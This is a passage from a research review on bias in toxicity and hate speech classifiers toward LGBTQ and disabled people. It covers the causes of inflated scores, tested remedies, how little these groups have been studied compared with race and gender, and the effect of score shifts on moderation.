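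For posts that remain ambiguous, Chance and Chang suggest human review instead of an automatic decision. Reviewers will often not know the author's identity either, and they will probably disagree with each other, given the low agreement among community members. But they can read the whole thread, see whether the people addressed took offence, and leave a post up when they are unsure.

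## Why the scores shift and what reduces the shift

Borkan and colleagues suggest that unintended bias can enter a toxicity model through the mix of people who write comments online, the prejudices of the people who label those comments, and the way developers choose which comments to label. The network itself may also rely too heavily on single words or carry over associations from pretraining. Researchers have tried remedies aimed at most of these possible causes. Each remedy is also a test, because removing a cause that matters should shrink the difference in scores between groups.

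### Identity words in toxic training comments

Dixon and colleagues counted identity words in the Wikipedia comments they used for training. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In their test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) · P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

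The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each word.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| Queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| Homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| Heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
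| Bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The percentages for the rarer words are unreliable because a few comments either way would change them. "Transgender" appears in about 26 of the 127,820 comments and "bisexual" in about 38.

These percentages imply a change in z, the number that a classifier turns into a score. When the chance that a comment is toxic rises from 9.6 to 58 per cent, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise from −2.2 to 0.3. A classifier that treated "gay" as evidence independent of the other words would therefore add about 2.5 to z whenever the word appeared. This would raise the score of a harmless comment with a z of −2 from 0.12 to 0.62. The word does predict toxicity in the training comments, but the classifier is wrong to add the same amount to "I am a gay man", where the other words show that the comment is harmless.

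Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles. They assumed the texts were harmless, and when they checked 1,000, 99.5 per cent were. For each of the most affected words, they added enough texts to bring the toxic share down to the overall average. They did this separately for different text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. Based on the frequencies above, correcting the imbalance for "gay" alone would have taken about 3,200 of the new texts.

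They then tested the model on 77,000 template sentences. For each of about 50 identity terms, they measured how far the false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29 per cent, from 74.13 to 52.94. With about 50 terms, the total for one model can't exceed about 50, so these totals probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The corresponding total for missed toxicity also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, and the AUC on real comments hardly changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after). For a control model, the researchers added 4,620 random Wikipedia texts instead, and the false positive total rose slightly to 77.72. The improvement therefore came from training on harmless text that contained identity words, not just from adding more text.

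The imbalance is evidently one cause, but most of the difference remained after the researchers corrected it, possibly because encyclopaedia articles read very differently from comments. A network could learn that "gay" is harmless in an article without changing how it scores the word in a short personal remark.

Dixon and colleagues tested rebalancing on convolutional networks, and it may also work less well on BERT-family models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on the same Wikipedia data after removing mentions of identity terms, either from all comments or only from toxic ones. This reduced the bias only in networks that had no pretraining. Perhaps a pretrained network can apply what it learns about one word to others with similar meanings, so that hostile comments containing a slur for gay people still affect the score for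 "gay". However, the researchers did not test adding harmless mentions, which would give the network new examples to learn from.

### Comments about mental illness

For disability, the closest equivalent to these word counts comes from Hutchinson and colleagues, who examined the 4,889 Civil Comments labelled as mentioning mental illness. Raters had marked 1,030 of them (21 per cent) as toxic, compared with 8 per cent of the whole dataset. To find out what other topics came up in these comments, the researchers looked for words that were more common in them than in other comments.

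They first made the groups comparable. They repeated toxic comments about mental illness at random until there were 3,859, the same as the number of harmless ones, and then drew 3,859 toxic and 3,859 harmless comments that did not mention it. For each word and two-word phrase, they calculated a log-odds score. In simplified form, for a word that appears a times in comments about mental illness and b times in an equal amount of other text, the score is:

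score ≈ ln(a / b) / √(1/a + 1/b)

The numerator measures how much more common the word is in the first group. The denominator is the standard error, which is large when the counts are small. If a word appears 90 times in one group and 10 times in the other, the score is 2.20 / 0.33 = 6.6. A score above 1.96 is statistically significant. The full method also adjusts the counts so that very rare words don't get extreme scores.

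As expected, names for the condition scored highest, such as "mentally ill" (23.1). Words about treatment also scored highly, including "help" (9.7) and "treatment" (9.6), but so did "homeless" (12.2), "guns" (8.4), "drugs" (6.2), "alcohol" (5.0) and "police" (4.8). News commenters evidently mention mental illness often when they discuss homelessness, shootings and addiction. A classifier trained on their comments may learn to associate mental illness with those subjects.

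A score rises with the number of times a word appears as well as with the strength of its association, so the scores do not rank the associations by strength. A word that appeared 900 times in one group and 100 times in the other would score 21, although the ratio is the same as in the example above. Repeating the toxic comments also inflated some scores, because each comment appears nearly four times on average and the formula counts every copy as new evidence.

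Hutchinson and colleagues call these patterns a likely explanation for the biases they found, but they did not test this by training a classifier on altered data. The toxicity scores in their study came from Perspective, whose English model was trained on other comments. The "unbiased" version of Toxic-BERT was trained on Civil Comments, yet the word "depression" did not raise its toxicity score in Venkit and colleagues' templates. In the log-odds calculation used for "gay", a toxic share of 21 per cent instead of 8 would add only about 1.1 to z, raising a score from 0.12 to 0.29. The imbalance for mental illness is weaker than the one for "gay" in the Wikipedia data, and it may affect phrases like "mentally ill" more than the names of particular conditions.

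### Over-reliance on single words

BERT can use context, so it could in principle learn that "gay" signals abuse only in certain company. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to make it do so by penalising the network for reacting to identity words on their own. They estimated the importance of a word, φ(w), by masking it and recording how much the raw hate score fell. They repeated this with different neighbouring words, so that φ reflected the word itself and not the phrase around it. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

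loss = classification loss + α · Σ φ(w)², summed over the listed identity words in the text

The setting α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, a word with an importance of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.5 adds 0.025. Training therefore pushes the importance of identity words towards zero, but the network can still respond to combinations such as an identity word followed by an insult.

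The researchers trained BERT-base on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To measure false positives, they collected New York Times texts that contained the identity words and assumed that none was hateful. They also tried the simpler remedy of deleting identity words from all the texts.

| Method | Hateful Gab posts caught | F1 on Gab | News texts flagged, after training on Gab | News texts flagged, after training on Stormfront |
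|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8% | 0.68 | 22.2% | 7.7% |
| Identity words deleted | 60.1% | 0.63 | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 0.70 | 16.8% | 6.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 0.67 | 9.9% | 4.6% |

For the Gab model, deleting the words and applying the strong penalty both cut false positives on news by more than half. Deleting the words also made BERT miss more hate, because it could no longer tell whether an insult was aimed at a group. With the penalty, it missed slightly less hate than before. On Gab itself, however, the strong penalty increased the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged from about 107 to about 143 out of 1,214, going by the average precision and recall. The gain on news may therefore not carry over to a forum where people write about the same groups with more hostility.

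Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments and confirmed only some of the results. The weak penalty lowered the share of news texts flagged from 29.5 to 25.4 per cent in models trained on Gab, while the strong penalty raised it from 8.1 to 9.1 per cent in models trained on Stormfront. Both changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. The results replicated more closely for a cruder version of the penalty, which masks the word but leaves the neighbouring words unchanged. For models trained on Gab, it reduced false positives on news to about 10 per cent in both studies, but it also lowered F1 by about 0.04.

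The penalty applies only to words on the list. Kennedy and colleagues used 25 words that their simpler classifier had linked most strongly with hate, including "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" and "homosexual". The list has no term for disability and omits "bisexual", "queer" and "non-binary".

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, designed a method that needs no list. It acts on the weights that each of BERT's layers uses to mix the vectors in a text. If nearly all the weight for a word piece falls on itself, its new vector takes little account of context. Entropy measures how widely the weights a₁, a₂, … are spread:

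H = −Σ a · ln a

For a text of four pieces, H is 1.39 when each weight is 0.25 but only 0.17 when one weight is 0.97 and the others are 0.01. (The published method rescales the weights first, which makes the difference smaller.) The researchers averaged H over the pieces in each layer and rewarded the network for high values:

loss = classification loss − α · Σ H, summed over the layers

They tested this on three collections of tweets, two of them about misogyny. BPSN AUC is low when harmless sentences about a group score higher than hateful sentences about others. On the English misogyny tweets, it rose from 0.67 to 0.75. Overall accuracy on real tweets also improved slightly. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty raised BPSN AUC to 0.77, but only to 0.67, no better than plain BERT, when "woman" and "women" were missing from its list.

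The third collection covers many kinds of hate, and for this one Attanasio and colleagues used Dixon and colleagues' templates as the bias test. Their new version of BERT raised BPSN AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, while the list-based penalty lowered it to 0.56. F1 for hateful tweets rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but 88 per cent of the tweets are hateful, so a program that labelled every tweet hateful would score 0.94. On the templates, the published F1 scores imply that, at the standard cut-off, plain BERT flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences and the new version more than nine in ten. The new version ranked sentences better, so with a higher cut-off it might flag fewer harmless sentences while still catching hateful ones.

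Attanasio and colleagues also listed the words for which ordinary BERT spread its attention least. In the third collection, the ten published words were mostly slurs, along with "shut" and "okay", and included no neutral identity term such as "gay". Narrow attention may therefore explain why a classifier overreacts to a reclaimed slur better than it explains the score for "I am a gay man". Kennedy and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that neutral identity words cause false positives, because their penalty acted directly on those words.

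### Who rated the comments

A classifier trained on ratings by people who dislike gay people could learn to reproduce their judgments. Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters' identities affect their ratings by collecting five ratings from each of three pools of raters for 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans and the rest mentioned neither. The raters were all aged 18 to 35.

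On average, the rater pools hardly differed. The odds of choosing a more toxic rating were 0.957 times as high for raters who were neither LGBTQ nor African American as for LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters called 20 per cent of comments toxic, the others would call about 19.3 per cent toxic. The gap was larger for identity attacks (0.905) and threats (0.820), and LGBTQ raters again saw slightly more of both. So replacing the usual raters with LGBTQ raters would not generally lower toxicity labels.

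The average hides disagreements in both directions. For 12.5 per cent of comments, the mean ratings of the LGBTQ pool and the comparison pool were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. One comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Every LGBTQ rater marked it as toxic and no comparison rater did, so a classifier trained only on the comparison pool's ratings would learn to treat it as non-toxic. In other cases, such as the comment about fearing for gay relatives, the comparison raters objected to a harmless remark. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with 49 per cent of those with no disagreement. However, the researchers had chosen about two thirds of all the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71 per cent is only a little above what chance would produce.

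To see what difference the labels make to a classifier, Goyal and colleagues trained three BERT models, one for each pool.

| Test | Comparison raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences (AUC) | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck (AUC) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments (AUC) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on templates and HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. The Civil Comments result is hard to interpret because the test labels came from general raters, and the scores of a model trained to a different standard will differ from those labels. Training on LGBTQ raters' labels improved BPSN AUC for "queer" and "homosexual" and slightly for "gay". BPSN AUC fell for "gay" and "queer" when the labels came from African American raters, so labels from one minority group do not necessarily improve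 a model for another.

The scores of individual comments changed a great deal. The LGBTQ-trained model gave 0.115 to a comment that supported LGBT people and objected to calling gay marriage a sin, while the comparison model gave it 0.520. But the LGBTQ-trained model gave a higher score, 0.733 rather than 0.385, to another sympathetic comment, which asked how gay people could be failing to love God by doing what is natural to them. Raters' identities affect the scores of particular comments, but nothing in these results suggests that they are the main reason for the shift. The study had no pool of disabled raters and gave no separate results for transgender or non-binary raters.

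### What BERT learned in pretraining

BERT fills blanks in sentences about disabled and queer people with somewhat more negative words than in sentences about other people. Researchers often assume that these negative associations carry over into any classifier built on BERT. If so, models with stronger associations should produce more biased classifiers, and weakening the associations should reduce the bias.

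Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in the programs built on them. They used word2vec and fastText, two older systems that give each word one fixed vector. They made the vectors more or less biased, measured how close words for each group were to words such as "pleasant" or "career", and then built hate speech detectors and other programs on the vectors. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable relationship between bias in the vectors and differences in the programs' errors between groups. For gender bias in English hate speech detection, the relationship was positive when they altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the text used to make them.

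The two measurements used different words, so they might have captured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matched words. The correlation became moderate to high for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed weak or absent for hate speech detection.

BERT-family models give a similar result. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues measured how unevenly 19 pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, each associated different groups with pleasant and unpleasant words (*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, 2022). They then trained each model on Jigsaw's toxicity data and measured how much its false positive rate varied between groups. The six correlations between the word-association measures and this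 variation ranged from −0.37 to 0.28. When they used harmless and toxic words instead of pleasant and unpleasant ones in one of the association measures, its correlations were 0.04 for gender, 0.08 for race and 0.42 for religion. With only 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. It found a strong correlation (0.73) for race with a different hate speech dataset. Disability and sexual orientation were not covered.

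The measures of pretrained bias are part of the problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several of them on BERT-family models and found that many were incompatible. For gender, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that a strong correlation between pretrained bias and a finished program's bias can disappear when researchers measure the pretrained bias on a different dataset. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the pretrained associations do not matter, or that the tests measure them badly.

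Steed and colleagues avoided some of these problems by changing the pretrained network itself. They trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments and recorded its false positives for about 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' list. To measure the pretrained associations, they used a fill-in test like Hutchinson and colleagues' and scored the suggested words for negative sentiment. At first these associations seemed to explain the false positives, because terms with more negative associations also had more false positives (correlation 0.59).

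Training a RoBERTa network from random weights, with no pretraining, did not remove the bias, as it should have if pretraining were the source. The median bias fell slightly, but the pattern across terms stayed similar (correlation 0.64 with the pretrained version), and the largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not shrink. The network had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity from the rated comments alone. However, it was much less accurate than the pretrained version (67 per cent compared with 94), so its errors are an imperfect guide to those of a working classifier.

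In a regression that separated the influence of pretraining from that of the rated comments, a 0.1 increase in a term's average negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 3.7 per cent rise in its false positive rate. A 10 per cent increase in the share of its mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3 per cent rise. These are relative changes, so a false positive rate of 10 per cent would become about 10.4 or 10.6 per cent. Steed and colleagues conclude that the rated comments explain more of the bias than pretraining does. The original correlation probably arose because the same attitudes to gay people appear in both the pretraining text and the comments.

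Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found a partial exception in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model on one classification task with a bias remedy, then on a new task. According to Steed and colleagues, this extra step can reduce bias in the later task. Unlike editing pretrained associations, it uses labelled examples to teach the network how to handle identity words in a classification task. A developer who cannot change the final training data might still benefit from starting with such a model.

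### Newer remedies and the groups they cover

Developers can also replace the BERT classifier with a large language model. The four that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck had a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. The two BERT classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 would score 0.56 and 0.57 on this measure. Some of this gap comes from the BERT models' training tweets, and the newer models may have seen HateCheck's sentences during training, since the test has been public for years. But the improvement is very large, and the test covers trans and disabled people.

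Higher overall accuracy did not make the models treat every group alike. When Wang and Song changed only the group named in a hateful template, the classification changed for 10.5 per cent of templates with the model Hy4, 6.2 per cent with DeepSeek, 2.2 per cent with GLM and 0.9 per cent with MiniMax. These changes reflect missed hate, so a model can be accurate on harmless sentences and still miss more hate against some groups than others.

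A newer approach trains BERT-family models on ToxiGen's machine-written statements, both harmless and hateful, which is similar to Dixon and colleagues' remedy but on a larger scale. HateBERT trained this way still flagged 31 per cent of the harmless queer slang that Veloso and colleagues collected. It rated bisexual women's slang as the most toxic, while a simpler classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data rated gay men's slang as the most toxic. Machine-written statements probably contain little of this slang, so balancing the harmless and hateful ones would not teach a model that the slang is harmless.

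Few of these remedies have published results for disability or non-binary terms. Dixon and colleagues' templates include "nonbinary", "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", but the paper shows results for individual terms only as points on crowded charts. Attanasio and colleagues used the same terms but published only the average over all 50, so these four words make up 8 per cent of the result. That average could improve while the score for "deaf" got worse. Neither list includes autism or mental illness.

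*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports results for non-binary people separately. On a scale where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, German BERT scored 84.4 for non-binary people, compared with 10.4 for multilingual BERT and 16.7 for XLM-R. These scores describe the language models before they are trained to detect toxicity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites earlier research in which such scores changed but the finished program's behavior did not. A developer who brought German BERT's score closer to 50 would still need to train a toxicity classifier on the model and count the harmless sentences about non-binary people that the classifier flags.

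## How much less these groups have been studied than race and gender

Papers on disability bias often start by calling the subject neglected. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), for example, describes hate speech against disabled people as "relatively under-explored". Such statements seldom come with numbers, but several teams have surveyed the research on biased language technology and recorded which groups each paper covers, so the claim can be checked. The answer depends on the group and on whether one counts papers, datasets or usable results.

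### Counts by group

The most direct comparison is in *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023). It covers 273 papers released before 2024, which the reviewers found by searching four research collections for "bias", "fair" and "fairness" and then following citations. They counted 114 papers on gender, 36 on race, 24 on ethnicity, 12 on sexual orientation and 11 on disability. Gender has about ten times as many papers as sexual orientation or disability, and race about three times as many. The search terms named no group, so they should not have favoured any. Two of the four reviewers, Venkit and Wilson, had tested classifiers for disability bias themselves, so they are unlikely to have overlooked many papers on it.

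Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years. Of these, 151 covered gender and 57 covered race or ethnicity. Ghosh and Wilson give no figure for disability or sexual orientation, but each was presumably covered by fewer than 25 papers, the count for nationality, which is the smallest group on their list of the most studied. Race takes a larger share here than in the review by Gupta and colleagues, probably because Ghosh and Wilson counted a paper under every group it mentions. Their group totals add up to far more than 189, while those of Gupta and colleagues add up to only 239.

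In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) found 492 datasets of hateful text released between 2012 and March 2022, and noted which groups the datasets' creators named as targets. They describe disability as a rare target but don't give a number.

| Group | Papers on bias in language models, to 2023 | Papers on bias in AI, ten years to January 2025 | Datasets of hateful text, 2012 to March 2022 |
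|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 114 | 151 | 172 |
| Race | 36 (and 24 on ethnicity) | 57 (with ethnicity) | 188 |
| Sexual orientation | 12 | Not given | 110 |
| Disability | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| All reviewed | 273 | 189 | 492 |

The last column shows only a modest gap for sexual orientation, which may be an underestimate because Yu and colleagues counted a dataset as covering a group even if its creators only named the group when defining hate speech. Such definitions tend to repeat a standard list. In seven of the 15 widely used English datasets that the team examined more closely, the creators named target groups in their definition but did not label which group each text attacked. Only three datasets had labels for exactly the groups named. Without those labels, it is hard to work out a classifier's error rate for any one group. A study of false positives also needs harmless text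 about the same people, which data on hate do not provide.

Disability comes up more often in those 15 datasets than their descriptions suggest. Using a keyword list, Yu and colleagues found disability terms in 9 per cent of the hateful texts, the same share as for race and slightly more than for sexuality. Nearly all of these texts come from four datasets, where the share is 14 to 27 per cent, and in the others it is at most 3 per cent. The keywords came largely from a lexicon of hate speech, so many matches are probably slurs for disabled people used as general insults. If a classifier were trained on these texts, words for disability would appear in its training data mainly as abuse.

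### Counts that do not match up

Reviews of a single group are harder to compare. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) found 79 papers about race in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP). Weber and colleagues found 86 papers about queer people in the same archive, but this slightly higher count does not necessarily mean that researchers have paid more attention to queer people than to race.

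However, Field and colleagues searched the archive as it stood in December 2020, while Weber and colleagues included papers from 2025, and 19 of their 86 papers came from a single conference that year. Field and colleagues searched for "race", "racial" and "racism", and discarded more than half of the 165 papers they found, often because a paper used "racist" only as a label or mentioned race only as a topic for future work. Weber and colleagues searched for ten terms, including "queer", "lgbt*" and "transgender". They got 3,864 results, including many duplicates and some papers by people named Gay, and kept 55 after filtering them manually. They then added the 19 conference papers and, judging by the total, 12 others that they already knew or found elsewhere. Their terms did not include "homosexual", "asexual" or "non-binary" on its own, so the search could have missed papers that use only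 those words.

Counting only papers on abusive language or hate speech gives a more useful comparison for toxicity scores. Field and colleagues placed 21 of the papers they surveyed in this area, and Weber and colleagues placed 15, although Weber and colleagues' search ran almost five years longer and they allowed a paper to belong to several categories. Field and colleagues assigned each paper to one. Only 12 of the 86 papers on queer people examine how systems misread slurs and identity terms, the problem behind most false positives for these groups. Pronouns are the subject of 25, mainly in translation or in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to.

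Hobbs (2025), in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, counts 55 papers. Hobbs included any paper that measured bias by sexuality, even as one of several categories, whereas Weber and colleagues left out papers that only listed sexuality among other traits. Gupta and colleagues' 12 seems to cover papers mainly about bias by sexual orientation. Each figure is correct by its own criteria, but dividing one of them by a count of race papers from another review would give a meaningless ratio. Differences in search methods are still too small to explain the gap with gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes a review of 304 papers on gender bias that only covered work up to June 2021, almost four years before Hobbs finished collecting.

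### Gender research that stops at two genders

Most papers on gender compare men with women, so the number of gender papers is a poor measure of how much non-binary people have been studied. For *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias ("nearly 200" in the abstract). They took 126 from existing bibliographies in 2020 and drew another 50 at random from a search in 2021.

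| How the paper treats gender | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Includes non-binary people in both theory and method | 1 | 4 |
| Includes transgender people in both theory and method | 1 | 7 |

Over both rounds, five of the 176 papers (about 3 per cent) included non-binary people. At that rate, about three of the 114 gender papers in Gupta and colleagues' review would include them. At the second round's rate of 8 per cent, about nine would. Both estimates are lower than the 11 papers on disability.

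The rise from 1 in 126 to 4 in 50 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40), but the two rounds also drew their papers from different places. In Ghosh and Wilson's later review, 138 of the 151 gender papers (91 per cent) still considered only two genders, almost the same as the 90 per cent in Devinney and colleagues' two rounds combined.

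Many researchers know about the omission. 114 of the 138 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review mention it as a limitation. Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not change their methods to match.

### Few papers, few results and weak results

A few papers can provide useful evidence about a group, because one careful study can test many phrases. Disability is the clearest example, with Hutchinson and colleagues testing 56 phrases and Venkit and colleagues testing several BERT-family classifiers. The research on disability still lacks error rates on real comments, which more studies of template sentences would not provide.

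Research on non-binary people's pronouns is fairly active, but it mostly concerns translating them and working out whom they refer to, so it does not show whether changing "he" to "xe" raises a toxicity score. Many studies measure what BERT learned about sexual orientation in pretraining, but few measure how often a finished classifier flags harmless comments about lesbians or bisexual people.

Some of the existing results are weak. Hobbs judged that 38 of the 55 papers on sexuality bias don't clearly define sexuality, and that three more have no discernible framework. A test that compares "a gay man" with "a man" gives a valid score shift even without a definition, but the vagueness matters more when researchers combine several groups and report one number for "LGBTQ" people. Forty of the papers rely on lists of identity words, ten cover only homosexuality or heterosexuality, and three add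 only bisexuality.

Careless comparisons undermine results more directly. One CrowS-Pairs item, meant to measure bias by sexual orientation, contrasts "lesbians" with "white". As Hobbs points out, being white is not an alternative to being a lesbian. If a model assigns one version a higher probability, the result could reflect race, sexuality or which word fits the sentence. Sixteen of the 55 papers also measure bias with an automatic toxicity or hate classifier, which may itself be biased.

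The literature on race is larger, but many of its results depend on the same assumptions. Field and colleagues found that many of the 79 papers they reviewed reused the same few resources. Nine used one collection of tweets in which a statistical model had estimated each writer's likely race or ethnicity, and 11 used existing lists of first names. None of the common resources included people's own descriptions of their race.

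### Why the gap persists

Researchers tend to study groups for which data is already available. Ghosh and Wilson found that papers explaining their focus on gender most often cited existing large datasets with gender labels. Some used gender as an example and assumed the findings would apply to other groups, which Ghosh and Wilson criticise. A remedy tested on "he" and "she" may not work for disability, because there are dozens of phrases for it, most have no natural opposite, and people disagree about which are polite.

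Devinney and colleagues quote a paper that assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". A team that follows this reasoning produces another two-gender dataset, which the next team may adopt for the same reason.

Researchers also leave small groups out when they calculate results. Jigsaw's 2019 contest, for example, excluded every group with too few test comments. Collecting more comments at random would be expensive. If one comment in 20,000 mentions physical disability, a team would have to label ten million to obtain 500. Searching for relevant words is cheaper, but it finds only comments that contain the words on the list.

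Those lists often handle queer identities badly. Dorn and colleagues cite a finding that WordNet, a large dictionary database used in language technology, covered only 39 per cent of the topical terms from a national survey of transgender people. They also note that popular lists of offensive English do not separate slurs from neutral LGBTQ words. Hobbs found papers that filed "transgender" or "non-binary" under sexual orientation despite having a separate gender category. Another team dropped "queer" from its analysis because it belonged to both categories. Such errors can inflate the count for sexuality and understate the count for gender identity, and they make it harder to tell which group a result describes.

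Most of the research focuses on English, including more than 90 per cent of the papers in Gupta and colleagues' review and 61 per cent of Yu and colleagues' datasets. Weber and colleagues report that 76.7 per cent of the queer papers cover English, some alongside other languages. Research on race is also mostly in English, so language does not explain why disability has been studied less than race. The focus on English leaves moderators in other languages with little evidence about any of these groups. It also means that the counts miss some work. For example, Spanish and Italian workshops outside the ACL Anthology have run competitions on anti-gay hate and reclaimed slurs, and a Spanish-language competition on hopeful messages, which initially focused on queer people, drew 8 papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024.

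Research on these groups seldom involves their members. Only 3 of the 15 hate and toxicity papers in Weber and colleagues' review involved queer people as stakeholders. This lack of participation probably affects the quality of results more than the number of papers does. Raters who do not know a community's slang may label a friendly joke as abuse, and a larger study with the same raters would contain the same error.

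### Whether the gap is closing

The number of papers is growing, at least for queer people. One conference in 2025 supplied more than a fifth of Weber and colleagues' collection, and researchers released new datasets of queer slang and reclaimed slurs in 2026. The gap may still not be closing, because research on race and gender may be growing as fast, and no review here repeats the same search in different years for every group.

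Recent research on disability has largely focused on models that write text. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 everyday questions that did not mention disability, such as how parents can support their children's education at home. They then rewrote each question nine times to name a type of disability, which added 2,106 questions, and put them all to 21 language models. They compared the answers with the word-list tool VADER, with a classifier of how favourably a text portrays people, and with another language model that rated quality.

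Depending on the model, VADER rated between 50 and 62 per cent of the answers about disability at least 5 per cent worse than the matching neutral answer. These figures are hard to interpret. Two different answers rarely get the same score, so even if disability made no difference, the answer about disability would score lower nearly half the time. VADER also gives low scores to clinical terms such as "hearing loss", which a helpful answer may have to repeat. The judge model's figures avoid this problem and vary much more, from 23 to 57 per cent. In further tests, one Llama model's average scores for questions about visual impairment were significantly worse, so random variation does not explain all of the difference.

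For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) relied on people instead of automatic scores. They held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and gave disabled contributors an effective veto over which kinds of harm to include. They then gave three language models 175 prompts each, and pairs of annotators from a group of four judged the 525 responses. After a fifth person settled disagreements, 23.6 per cent of the responses counted as harmful. More than half of the prompts were deliberately provocative, so this is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

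The harms were mostly stereotypes, bad advice and pity. When asked how a blind person could cook an egg, a model suggested touching the hot pan. Involving disabled people exposed dangers like this, which a search for rude words would miss. The four annotators all had experience of disability, but they disagreed on 27 per cent of the responses.

Neither benchmark measures how a toxicity classifier scores a disabled person's comment. Researchers have, however, continued to test how such a classifier scores racial dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the "original" version of Toxic-BERT on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African-American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The average identity hate scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively.

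Ghimire had no human toxicity ratings and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so some of the gap may come from tweets that were rude. The dialect labels also came from a statistical model. Field and colleagues had found the same tweet collection in nine earlier papers. Because it was ready to download, Ghimire, an independent researcher, could test 20,000 real tweets. Venkit and Wilson had only 211 social media posts for their test of Toxic-BERT with disability terms.

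## What happens when the scores are used

A biased score harms someone only when a person or a program acts on it. Hutchinson and colleagues describe three hypothetical ways a site could use toxicity scores: removing comments automatically, deciding which comments human moderators review first, and warning writers before they post. They did not study a real site, but we can use made-up scores to work out how much a shift would matter in each setting.

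Suppose that 1,000 harmless comments mention deafness, and that without the mention they would score as follows.

| Toxicity score | Comments |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 700 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 150 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 70 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 25 |
| Above 0.5 | 15 |

The next table is based on three assumptions: scores are spread evenly within each band, the cut-off is 0.5, and the mention adds the same amount to every score. It uses three shifts from Hutchinson and colleagues' tests of Perspective: the average shifts for recommended phrases (0.007) and non-recommended phrases (0.057) in Reddit sentences, and the shift for "I am a deaf person" (0.36). The last column shows the place of one comment, which would otherwise score 0.02, in a queue with 1,000 other comments that have the same spread of scores and don't mention deafness.

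| Shift | Comments above the cut-off | Comments it overtakes in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | – |
| 0.007 | 17 | 49 |
| 0.057 | 29 | 399 |
| 0.36 | 240 | 812 |

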